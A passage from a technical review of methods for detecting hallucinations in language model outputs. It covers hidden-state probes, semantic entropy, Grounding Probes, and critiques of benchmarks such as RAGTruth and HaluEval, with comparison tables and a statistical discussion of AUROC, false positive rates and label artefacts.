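Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give an entropy of 0. If seven share one meaning and three share another, the entropy is 0.61, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.3. Kossen and colleagues divided the questions into "high" and "low" entropy and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer. Training requires ten extra answers per question but no correct answers, and the trained probe needs only the single answer.

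On questions like those in training, the entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels. The average difference in AUROC was under 3 points for every model, and neither method was consistently ahead. On tasks absent from training, the entropy probes did better. Computing semantic entropy in full worked better still, but it requires generating ten more answers for each question.

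Kossen and colleagues also checked that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty. When they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too, although the probe's training data included no passages. They suspect that on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, a probe can predict entropy just from the type of question, because many of the questions need only a yes or no, which leaves little room for answers to differ.

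The probe misses errors that a model makes consistently, no matter how much training data it has. When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, so the probe learns to classify that answer as safe.

### Adding learned vectors to the input

An ordinary probe uses the hidden states a language model already produces. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few learned vectors into the model's input, usually before the text. Like a written instruction, these vectors change the hidden states of the text that follows. They are trained together with a linear classifier, while the language model stays frozen. With ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the detector has about 45,000 parameters, about eleven times as many as logistic regression on the same hidden states.

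The experiments tested the method on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA), using three sizes of the open model Qwen3. A program labelled each answer by matching it with the reference answer. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe, then that of the new method.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
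| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

The improvement is statistically significant everywhere except for the smallest model on MedQA, where neither detector is much better than guessing. But the linear probe may be a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh chose its layer on validation data but left the penalty on large weights at its default setting. Rathmayr and colleagues found that logistic regression on full hidden states largely memorised its training data with that setting. Larger models have longer hidden states, which give the probe more weights to fit. This might explain why the linear probe got worse on TriviaQA and GSM8K as the models grew, but it got better on MedQA, so overfitting can't be the only factor. A comparison with a well-tuned linear probe would show how much the learned vectors add.

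The method also needs more compute than a linear probe. Training for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K took about 27 hours on one data-centre GPU. Because vectors at the start of the input change every later hidden state, an operator can't reuse the hidden states that the model computed while writing its answer, so the model has to process the whole text a second time.

In another test, the detector scored each question before the model had answered it. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, it still beat the linear probe that had access to the answer. This is further evidence that much of what these probes detect is whether the model is likely to answer the question correctly. Neither method did well when Mrykhin and Malykh tested them on a dataset not used in training.

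### Invented details in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and the user can't tell from a single score for the whole answer which ones are wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token, to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them.

Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name or date and labeled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinations. Every token in a hallucinated name or date got the same label, which is often too broad because only some of the tokens may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore shifted gradually from using every token in each span to using only the highest-scoring one.

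With Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual answers, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. Allowing small changes to the language model's weights raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. These changes also affect what the model writes unless the training penalises that. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty kept the effect small with little loss of detection performance.

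The better probe caught only about 72% of invented details at a false positive rate of 10%. In an answer with 40 correct names and dates, it would wrongly flag about four of them. When the researchers used a probe to block short answers that looked wrong, reducing errors meaningfully also meant blocking about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method isn't yet reliable enough for production use.

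Errors in the labels make the exact scores uncertain. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 labels. In texts with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that Claude missed, and the probe may also have learned to copy Claude's mistakes.

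Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on text that other models had written. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model, and larger models made better detectors. Mrykhin and Malykh similarly found that the largest Qwen3 model was usually the best detector, whichever model had answered the question. Using a capable model to process the text may therefore be more useful than having access to the model that wrote it.

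### What hidden states add to the text

A probe with a high AUROC may still add little information beyond the answer's text and token probabilities. To measure how much a probe adds, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built the best detector they could without hidden states, using the question, the answer, the model's token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers. They then added a hidden-state probe and recorded the change.

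In one task, the models had to recall identification codes for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that didn't exist. Adding a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to the detector without hidden states raised the AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.944 by itself. The code alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same codes could appear in both training and test data. A different way of extracting the hidden states increased the gain from the probe only to 0.004.

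The probes helped more on multiple-choice questions about security. Adding the probe raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.822 to 0.850 with Qwen2.5-7B. Hidden states seem to contain some extra information, but how much depends heavily on the task and on what the operator already measures. The comparison doesn't show which detector needs less compute, because checking repeated answers for agreement requires generating them first.

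### How a Grounding Probe works

All the detectors above look for factual errors. The Grounding Probe of Rathmayr and colleagues looks for faithfulness errors, so it can compare the response with a source. It works in five steps:

1. An observer reads the source passages, the question and the response as one text. It generates nothing.
2. The method takes the hidden states at one layer near the middle of the observer and averages them over the response's tokens. It leaves out the tokens of the source and question, because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same prompt share them. The result is a vector h of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers.
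3. It standardises each number by subtracting the mean μ over the training data and dividing by the standard deviation σ. Without this step, the penalty on large weights would affect some numbers much more than others.
4. It compresses the vector to 512 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training vectors vary most.
5. Logistic regression turns the 512 numbers into a probability that the response contains an unsupported claim.

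Written as a formula, with W for the matrix that compresses the vector and v and b for the weights and constant of the logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(v·Wᵀ[(h − μ)/σ] + b)

The source still affects the average because the observer processes it before the response. Every step after the averaging except the sigmoid is linear, so the developer can merge the linear steps into a single weighted sum over the original vector, which takes less than half a millisecond.

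Rathmayr and colleagues describe this as the first probe on a model that didn't write the response. Obeso and colleagues had already tested their probes this way, though on factual errors and without a source.

### Results on RAGTruth

The researchers trained the probe on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses and tested it on its 2,700 test responses. They compared it with MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a source supports a claim, and with LettuceDetect, a fine-tuned text encoder that marks unsupported spans. Two of the researchers had also developed LettuceDetect.

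| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect (large) | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 3B observer | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 7B observer | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B observer | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B observer | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| 3B probe and LettuceDetect | 0.915 | 0.809 |
| 14B probe and LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

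The largest observer has almost five times as many parameters as the smallest but improves AUROC by only 0.015, so a small observer is good enough for most purposes. The probe ranks responses slightly better than LettuceDetect does, but LettuceDetect has a higher F1 at the default threshold.

A weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the span detector, works better than either score alone. In their survey, Alansari and Luqman warn that combining detectors helps little if they fail in the same cases, but these two seem to fail in different ones. On summaries, the 14B probe had an AUROC of 0.838 and LettuceDetect had 0.746, while LettuceDetect was slightly better on business descriptions.

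Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results. With equal weights, AUROC is practically unchanged, but F1 drops from 0.820 to 0.804. They note that RAG-HAT, a language model that other researchers fine-tuned for the task, has a published F1 of 0.839. The combination is therefore competitive on F1 but not the best available.

### Which design choices matter

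The choice of tokens made a large difference. In cross-validation on 5,000 training examples, averaging hidden states over the response gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, depending on the observer. Using only the second-last token, one of the positions Kossen and colleagues used, gave 0.63 to 0.70. An unsupported claim can appear anywhere in a long response, and the hidden state near the end may contain little information about a mistake several sentences earlier.

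The last token before the response gave an AUROC of only 0.52. Rathmayr and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since the observer hasn't processed the response at that point. But the prompt shows whether the task is to answer a question, summarise an article or describe a business, and hallucination rates differ greatly between these tasks. On the test split, knowing the task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73. A score so close to chance suggests that the 5,000 examples have a different mix of tasks, or that something went wrong with this measurement. The advantage of averaging over the response is large enough that it probably holds anyway, but its size is uncertain.

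The best layer was slightly past the middle of each observer. Using the final layer lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, probably because the last layers mainly help predict the next token. Azaria and Mitchell also got their best results on template statements from layers at or just past the middle, but a layer near the end worked best on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. A developer therefore has to test several layers for each new model and type of text.

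Reducing overfitting mattered as much as the choice of tokens. Across the four observers, compressing the vectors to 512 numbers largely stopped the classifier from memorising its training data and raised test AUROC from 0.79–0.85 to 0.88–0.89. Compressing them to 256 or 1,024 worked about as well. A tuned penalty on large weights did slightly better, but the researchers kept the compression because it works without tuning.

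They also trained probes on a much larger set of up to 428,619 question-answering examples without source passages. A program had labelled the answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.72. Comparing them with the RAGTruth probes exaggerates the effect of the labels, because the question-answering probes also used uncompressed vectors and observers with less precise weights. Their AUROCs were still 0.08 to 0.21 lower than those of RAGTruth probes that also used uncompressed vectors.

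### Asking the observer in words

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't require training a probe. They asked the same four observers whether any part of the response was unsupported by the source, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes.

| Observer | Asked in words | Probe |
|---|---|---|
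| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.661 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.728 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.418 | 0.888 |

These scores show that the hidden states contain information that the observers' answers didn't reflect, but they probably overstate the advantage of probes over LLM judges. The researchers wrote one prompt and didn't adjust it for any of the models. Llama's score is below chance, so it tended to give faithful responses a higher probability of "Yes" than unfaithful ones, which suggests a problem with the prompt. The probes were also trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the observers were given no examples. And all four observers are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading language model would do as a judge.

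### Why the overall score flatters the probe

The AUROC of 0.894 pools responses from all tasks and generators. Hallucination rates on the test split range from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. A detector that only identified which model wrote each response, and scored the response by that model's hallucination rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.72 without checking any claims. The observer is not given the generator's name, but models differ in writing style, and a probe could learn to use those differences.

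Computing AUROC separately for each group and then averaging removes this advantage. The 14B probe's score falls to 0.859 with grouping by task and 0.857 with grouping by generator. Its combination with LettuceDetect falls from 0.924 to about 0.90 with either grouping. The probe clearly does more than recognise tasks or generators, but the lower figures are a better guide for an operator who runs one model on one kind of task.

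The probe could also be using response length as a shortcut, since longer responses have more room for errors. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.664. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

The probe is weakest on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the only closed models in the dataset, even though the main reason to use an observer is that it can check closed models. These two models hallucinate in only about 10% of their responses. Adding LettuceDetect raises F1 on them from about 0.40 to between 0.56 and 0.58, and average AUROC from 0.818 to 0.865. For comparison, LUMINA, a detector that estimates how much a response relies on the retrieved text, has a reported average AUROC of 0.857 on the same two models.

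Missing labels may have lowered some of these scores. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) points out that RAGTruth's annotators overlooked many unsupported spans, so a detector that flags one of them is scored as producing a false positive. Other researchers had two annotators independently re-review 408 of the samples, and the number of marked spans went up. The missing labels matter most for models like GPT-4, where a few overlooked errors would noticeably change the number of hallucinated responses. A probe trained on RAGTruth may also have learned to ignore the kinds of error the annotators tended to miss.

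## Checking whether benchmarks measure hallucination at all

Apart from overlooked errors, a benchmark can mislead because its false answers are longer than its true ones, or because the correct answer is already in the text the detector reads. Either can let a detector score well. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues listed the properties a good benchmark should have and found that no existing benchmark has them all.

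Two studies go further and conclude that much of the apparent success of hallucination detectors comes from such flaws. Both found real problems but overstate them, and their results conflict with other results on the same datasets.

### Guaranteeing a catch rate

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how many false alarms an operator must accept to catch 95% of hallucinations. The detector averages three scores, each of which is higher when a response looks less faithful to its source:

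- the cosine distance between the response's embedding and that of the closest sentence in the source
- one minus the probability, according to an NLI model, that the source entails the response
- the share of the response's content words that overlap little with the source

Sinha sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. For a 95% target on HaluEval, it works like this:

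1. Collect labelled hallucinations that played no part in building the detector. Sinha used 629.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take 5% of 630 (one more than the number of hallucinations), which is 31 after rounding down, and use the 31st-lowest score as the threshold.
4. Flag every new response that scores at or above the threshold.

The 629 sorted scores leave 630 gaps, counting the two ends. If a new hallucination comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any gap. Since 31 gaps lie below the threshold, the chance of missing it is 31/630, or 4.9%. This holds however the scores are distributed. In Sinha's tests, even 300 examples were enough. But the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of hallucination, and it doesn't limit false alarms, so even random scores would satisfy it.

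### What the false positive rates mean

| Dataset | Origin of the hallucinations | False positive rate at the 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write false answers | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Natural errors by several models | 88% |
| WikiBio GPT-3 | Natural errors by GPT-3 | 50% |

The baseline for these false positive rates is 95%, because flagging 95% of all outputs at random would catch 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 95% of the good outputs. The detector's 88% on RAGTruth is therefore slightly better than random, and its 100% on HaluEval is slightly worse.

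A false positive rate of 100% on HaluEval means that roughly one hallucination in twenty scored as more faithful than every faithful response in the test. Sinha describes the two groups' scores as completely overlapping, but complete overlap would give a rate of about 95%.

The two figures for natural errors come from small samples. The RAGTruth test had 65 faithful responses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94.5%. WikiBio has only 238 passages, and 92% count as hallucinated, which leaves about 19 faithful ones. If Sinha put 40% of the faithful passages in the test set, as in the other experiments, the 50% comes from about eight passages, and the true figure could easily be 20% or 80%.

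The results across datasets don't fit Sinha's interpretation that embeddings can detect synthetic hallucinations but not real ones. HaluEval's false answers are also synthetic, yet the detector did worse on them than on the natural errors in RAGTruth and WikiBio. Unlike the errors in those three datasets, the swapped answers come from unrelated documents, so they often don't fit the topic.

Sinha also suggests that training on human preferences is a cause, because it rewards models for sounding plausible, which makes their errors harder to spot. That may be true, but none of the experiments compares a model before and after such training.

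The study provides less evidence about trained detectors. Sinha fitted logistic regression to the three scores using 200 examples, which raised AUROC on HaluEval from 0.81 to 0.83 but left the false positive rate at 100%. Sinha didn't train a classifier head on the full embedding, which would have had hundreds of inputs instead of three. Sinha argues that no boundary could work, citing a two-dimensional plot in which faithful and hallucinated responses are mixed together. But points that overlap in two dimensions can still be separable in the original space.

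### The judge's 7%

Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each of 200 HaluEval responses was faithful to its document. The model wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful responses, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%. Sinha presents this as proof that a model that reasons can do what embeddings can't.

Comparing the false positive rates of 7% and 100% is unfair, because the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, while the embedding-based detector had to catch 95%. When Sinha lowered the detector's target to 67%, its false positive rate was about 78%, which is still far worse than the judge's rate and worse than the 67% that random flagging would give.

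These figures come from the first version of the paper. The revised version, which Sinha posted a day later, lists the 7% under 95% recall and gives the judge an F1 of 0.91. At a recall of 67%, F1 can't exceed 0.80 even with no false alarms, so at least one version is wrong about the judge.

The two versions of the paper also give different costs for the judge, $0.10 per thousand checks in the first and $15 in the revised one. The revised paper puts the embedding-based detector at $0.10 per thousand, so if the lower figure for the judge is right, the two cost the same. The detector would still be much faster, taking 12 milliseconds per response compared with 1,800 for the judge.

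### Datasets that give away the answer

A comparison from May 2026 makes a similar objection to tests of hidden-state probes. It covers 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets. It also covers four of those methods on 11 other open models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using two of the datasets.

Their main concern is teacher forcing, in which researchers insert a ready-made answer into a model's input, instead of letting the model write its own, and record the hidden states. In four of the six datasets, the input also contained the correct answer, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the response matched it. No operator could make that comparison in practice.

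To test how well word matching alone would score, the researchers built a control that compares the words of the response with the reference answer and ignores the hidden states. The table shows AUROCs for the control and four of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
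| The researchers' multi-layer probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The control scored 0.98, so HaluEval is almost trivial for a detector that has the reference answer. The multi-layer probe doesn't necessarily work by matching, because two detectors can have similar AUROCs for different reasons. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on the same dataset, so having a correct answer in the input doesn't guarantee a high score.

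In a second run, which gives stronger evidence, Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, and the multi-layer probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The researchers attribute the drop to the teacher-forced format. But the second run also tested the probe on Llama's own mistakes instead of falsehoods ChatGPT had written on request, and those mistakes may be harder to detect. Whatever the cause, 0.62 is the better guide for operators, because a deployed detector has to judge a model's own mistakes.

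Researchers can avoid this problem without giving up HaluEval. *CHORD* (2026) gives the models only the source passage and the question, and has them answer from the passage. It uses the hallucinated answer only to help label what they write. But a capable model with the right passage will often answer correctly, so it may take many questions to collect enough errors.

### Problems in the comparison itself

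The researchers conclude that most methods perform near chance without the artefacts, and that the exceptions are SAPLMA and their own multi-layer probe. Across all 12 models, both average 0.88 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA averages 0.71 and the multi-layer probe 0.67.

The HaluBench result is less reassuring than it looks, because two thirds of the dataset consists of ready-made answers from HaluEval, even though the researchers treat it as free of the teacher-forcing problem. The best method also did about as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set. A head with thousands of inputs can learn from 20 examples only if the two classes differ in a strong, simple way. That difference could be faithfulness, but it could equally be length or writing style.

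TruthfulQA is also a doubtful measure of hallucination. The researchers regard a result as suspect if it beats the control by less than 0.05. Their own probe beats the control by 0.04 on TruthfulQA, but they still describe the signal as verified.

Several published numbers contradict each other. The text gives 0.57 as the ceiling for any method on RAGTruth, but the results table lists 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much the hidden states vary. On MedHallu, a medical dataset, the multi-layer probe has an AUROC of 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in a table meant to verify the high scores. The claim that nothing works on RAGTruth depends on these figures, though the objection to including reference answers in the input does not.

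### When labels reward wording or length

Even when models write their own answers, the labels can favour the wrong detectors. Many studies label an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, in the same order. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares these labels with human judgements on 200 answers from Mistral-7B. People agreed that an answer was wrong in only 40% of the cases ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations, compared with 74% of those marked by a GPT-4o-mini judge. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

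Switching from ROUGE-L labels to the judge's labels lowered the scores of several detectors. EigenScore, which uses hidden states to measure how consistent repeated answers are, fell from 0.873 to 0.669 for Mistral on Natural Questions. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31% relative to the original score; the paper's figure of 45.9% is relative to the lower score.

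A probable reason is that ROUGE-L penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes a correct ten-word sentence, the overlap score is low and the answer counts as a hallucination. A detector that responds to length then appears to detect errors. Simple measures such as the mean and spread of answer lengths did about as well as semantic entropy, which requires far more computation.

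Length also predicts human labels in some datasets. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's hallucination rate, on what appears to be RAGTruth, rises from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest fifth. If the rate rises steadily in between, predicting the labels from length alone would give an AUROC of about 0.74.

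But length may partly reflect the type of task. Across all models in RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering, 0.515 on summaries and 0.482 on business descriptions. Longer responses are therefore riskier mainly in question answering. Developers should test for length as a shortcut within each task, since a pooled test mixes the effects of length and task.

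A detector can also use the question to predict the label. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that reported scores partly reflect patterns in the questions that help on the benchmark but not in other settings. This is consistent with the low accuracy that Servedio and colleagues found when they kept only questions that a model answered correctly about half the time.

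### Why HaluEval looks both easy and impossible

On HaluEval, plain cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.94 in Marín's 2025 study, while Sinha's detector did worse than random flagging. Three differences probably help explain the gap, but this is partly inference because nobody has run both methods on the same answers.

The most important difference is what each method compares the answer with. The word-overlap control uses the reference answer, and a correct HaluEval answer is the reference answer, so the control only has to detect a match. Marín's results concern the answer's similarity to the question. Sinha's embedding score measures the answer's distance from the closest sentence in the source.

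Answer length could make these comparisons give opposite results. Suppose a question asks which party a politician belongs to, and the dataset gives "Conservative" as the correct answer and "The politician belongs to the Labour Party" as the false one. The false answer is a full sentence on the same subject as the question, so its embedding is probably close to the question's. It is probably also closer than the single word "Conservative" to a source sentence about the politician's party. Closeness to the question would then be a good sign of a false answer, but closeness to the source would rank the false answer above the true one.

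This explanation would account for both results, but two findings count against it. Marín's 2026 paper reports that correct answers were closer to the question than false ones, the reverse of the 2025 result. Sinha reports an AUROC of 0.72 for the source-distance score, and a score that pointed the wrong way should have an AUROC below 0.5. Sinha may have reversed the direction before computing it, but the paper mentions an inversion only for the NLI model. A simple test of the explanation would be to rewrite every answer as a full sentence of similar length and run both methods again.

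The choice of metric also matters. AUROC averages over all pairs of good and hallucinated outputs, whereas the false positive rate at 95% recall depends on the hallucinations that are hardest to detect. A detector that scores 90% of hallucinations above every good output and the other 10% below all of them has an AUROC of 0.90, but it has to flag every good output to catch 95% of hallucinations.

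The NLI model in Sinha's study behaved somewhat like this. It gave faithful responses an average entailment probability of 0.93 and hallucinations an average of 0.42, and its AUROC was 0.81. But it gave some hallucinations probabilities very close to 1. To catch 95% of all hallucinations, Sinha had to flag every response with a probability below about 0.999, which included nearly all the faithful ones.

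But the metric can't explain everything. At 67% recall, the embedding-based detector wrongly flagged 78% of good responses. Recall can't fall as the threshold loosens, so it is at most 67% for false positive rates up to 78%, and at most 100% above that. The AUROC is therefore no higher than 0.78 × 0.67 + 0.22 × 1, or 0.74. A similarity score with an AUROC of 0.94 must reflect something else, or different data.

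Older results also show that the measured performance of similarity-based detectors depends strongly on the dataset and the metric. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) tested two baselines that score answers by the cosine similarity of embeddings. Their AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.77 on questions about film casts and books, but 0.95 to 0.97 on questions about countries' capitals. Even on the capitals, one of the baselines had a balanced accuracy of only 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, because its threshold was in the wrong place even though it ranked the answers almost perfectly.

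### Why probes fail on RAGTruth in one study and succeed in another

The second clash is harder to attribute to the benchmark. In the May 2026 comparison, nearly every method scored close to chance on RAGTruth, including SAPLMA at 0.46 and semantic entropy probes at 0.49. Rathmayr and colleagues' Grounding Probes scored 0.879 to 0.894. They also cite earlier tests on responses from Llama models, in which SAPLMA scored 0.803 and semantic entropy probes 0.809. So 0.57 is not a general ceiling for probes on RAGTruth.

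The two studies trained their probes very differently:

| | May 2026 comparison | Grounding Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses for training | 400 of 500 | 15,090 |
| Numbers per response | 8,192 (SAPLMA) or 49,164 (multi-layer probe) | 512 after compression |
| Position of the layers | 60% to 85% of the way through the model | 50% to 58% |
| Tokens used | The last one (SAPLMA) | The average over the response |

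The biggest problem is probably having too few examples for so many inputs. With 8,192 numbers per response and only 400 responses, logistic regression can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. A good fit to the training data is then weak evidence that the classifier will work on new responses. Grounding Probes have about 29 training examples for every input, whereas the multi-layer probe has more than 120 inputs for every example.

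Overfitting alone doesn't seem to fully explain the result. The uncompressed probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained also memorised their data but still scored 0.79 to 0.85 on new responses. Reading only the last token, as SAPLMA does, probably hurt as well. The choice of layers probably mattered less, because the May 2026 probes stopped before the final layer. Each of these problems could be worse with 400 training examples than with the 5,000 or more in Rathmayr and colleagues' work.

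Another possibility is that the probes never received the responses. The May 2026 researchers describe RAGTruth as a case where there is no answer text to exploit. If they meant that the probes received only the prompt, near-chance scores would be unsurprising. Rathmayr and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.52 from the last token before the response.

The sample is also small enough for chance to affect the results. Even if all 500 responses served in turn as test data, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.05 in either direction. The best of 22 methods with no detection ability could reach 0.55 or more by luck, so the supposed ceiling of 0.57 may be mostly due to chance.

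To settle this, one could train a Grounding Probe on 400 responses and SAPLMA on all 15,090, using the same input text for both. If the amount of training data is the main cause, the Grounding Probe should do poorly and SAPLMA should do well. The existing results already suggest that a few hundred labelled responses may not be enough for an operator, and that a probe that fails with that many might still work with more.

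### Does reading the source and response together explain the difference?

Sinha's embedding score compares separate vectors for the source sentence and the response, whereas a Grounding Probe's observer processes both texts together. This difference may explain why the probe succeeds.

Processing both texts together can't be the whole reason the probes do well, because other models do this too and perform much worse. When Rathmayr and colleagues looked at each RAGTruth task separately, MiniCheck had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.61. The observers themselves did far worse than the probes when asked for a verdict in words. In Sinha's study, a cross-encoder, which reads both texts at once, had a false positive rate of 99% on HaluEval at the 95% target.

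Training on RAGTruth's labels seems to matter as much. LettuceDetect was trained on them, as the Grounding Probes were. It reads the source and response together, and it reached 0.864 without using a large language model's hidden states. MiniCheck and the prompted observers were not trained on these labels. Some of the trained detectors' advantage may come from having learned the conventions of RAGTruth's annotators.

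None of these studies tested a classifier head trained on RAGTruth's 15,090 labels using separate embeddings of the source and the response. If such a classifier came close to 0.89, that would suggest similarity scores fail mostly because they lack this training. If it stayed near 0.73, the score achievable from knowing the task alone, that would suggest a detector has to read the two texts together. In theory, the second outcome is more likely for long sources, because one vector can't preserve every detail that a response might get wrong.

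## Transfer to other datasets, subjects and generators

Most of the scores so far come from test data that resembled the training data, but real traffic often differs from it. A company may use its detector on a new task, in a field with its own jargon, or on answers from a model much newer than the training data. In published tests, a new dataset or task can make a good detector useless, while a new generator alone often lowers AUROC by only a few hundredths.

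A lower score on a new dataset can mean that the detector learned quirks of its training data or that the new dataset is harder. To tell these apart, researchers can train a second detector on the new dataset and compare both detectors' scores on it. Few do, so most published drops in score have more than one possible explanation.

### From RAGTruth to HaluEval

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their Grounding Probes on RAGTruth alone and tested them on HaluEval. The table gives the range of AUROCs across their four observers.

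| Task | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarisation | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not included | 0.682–0.804 |

With three of the four observers, the probe did better on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's. Since the probes had no HaluEval training data, its questions must be easier for them, possibly in part because of answer length. In RAGTruth's question answering, longer answers are more likely to contain errors, and HaluEval's false answers can be much longer than its correct ones. A probe that had learned to rate long answers as more likely to be wrong would therefore score better on both datasets. It couldn't have learned this from RAGTruth's summaries, where length predicts almost nothing. Rathmayr and colleagues showed that length explains little of the probe's overall score on RAGTruth, but they didn't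 check this on HaluEval.

One proposed explanation for the low dialogue scores is that RAGTruth contains no dialogue. This can't explain why summaries, which appear in both datasets, score 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval. The type of error may matter more for summaries. RAGTruth's errors are ordinary mistakes, whereas ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false summaries on request. Some of HaluEval's labels may also be wrong. Li and colleagues, who built it, warn that its quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions, and that the generated samples still need quality control.

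### A transfer test on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu got much worse results in *PARALLAX* (May 2026), their comparison of 22 detection methods, almost none of which worked on RAGTruth. They trained their multi-layer probe on each of six datasets in turn and tested it on all six. Across the 30 pairs with different training and test datasets, the average AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

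That average is less damning than it looks. With RAGTruth, the medical dataset MedHallu or a set of legal questions as training data, the probe scored below 0.5 even on the same dataset, so it had learned nothing that could transfer. The other three rows are more informative:

| Trained on | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | MedHallu | Legal | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.602 | 0.725 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.507 |
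| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.518 | 0.480 | 0.522 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.595 | 0.804 | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.522 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.73 on TruthfulQA and 0.91 on HaluBench. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Comparing scores within the table is safer. There, the score of the probe trained on HaluBench falls from 0.804 on HaluBench to between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other datasets.

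Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite the 0.725 that a probe trained on HaluEval scored on HaluBench as evidence that probes transfer well between datasets of the same kind. But they classify the two datasets as different kinds, HaluEval as having ready-made answers in the prompt and HaluBench as having freely generated ones. About two thirds of HaluBench also comes from HaluEval, so the probe was tested largely on false answers that ChatGPT had written under the same instructions as those in its training data.

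Given this overlap, the 0.560 in the other direction is surprisingly low. The probe may depend more on prompt format than on the content the datasets share.

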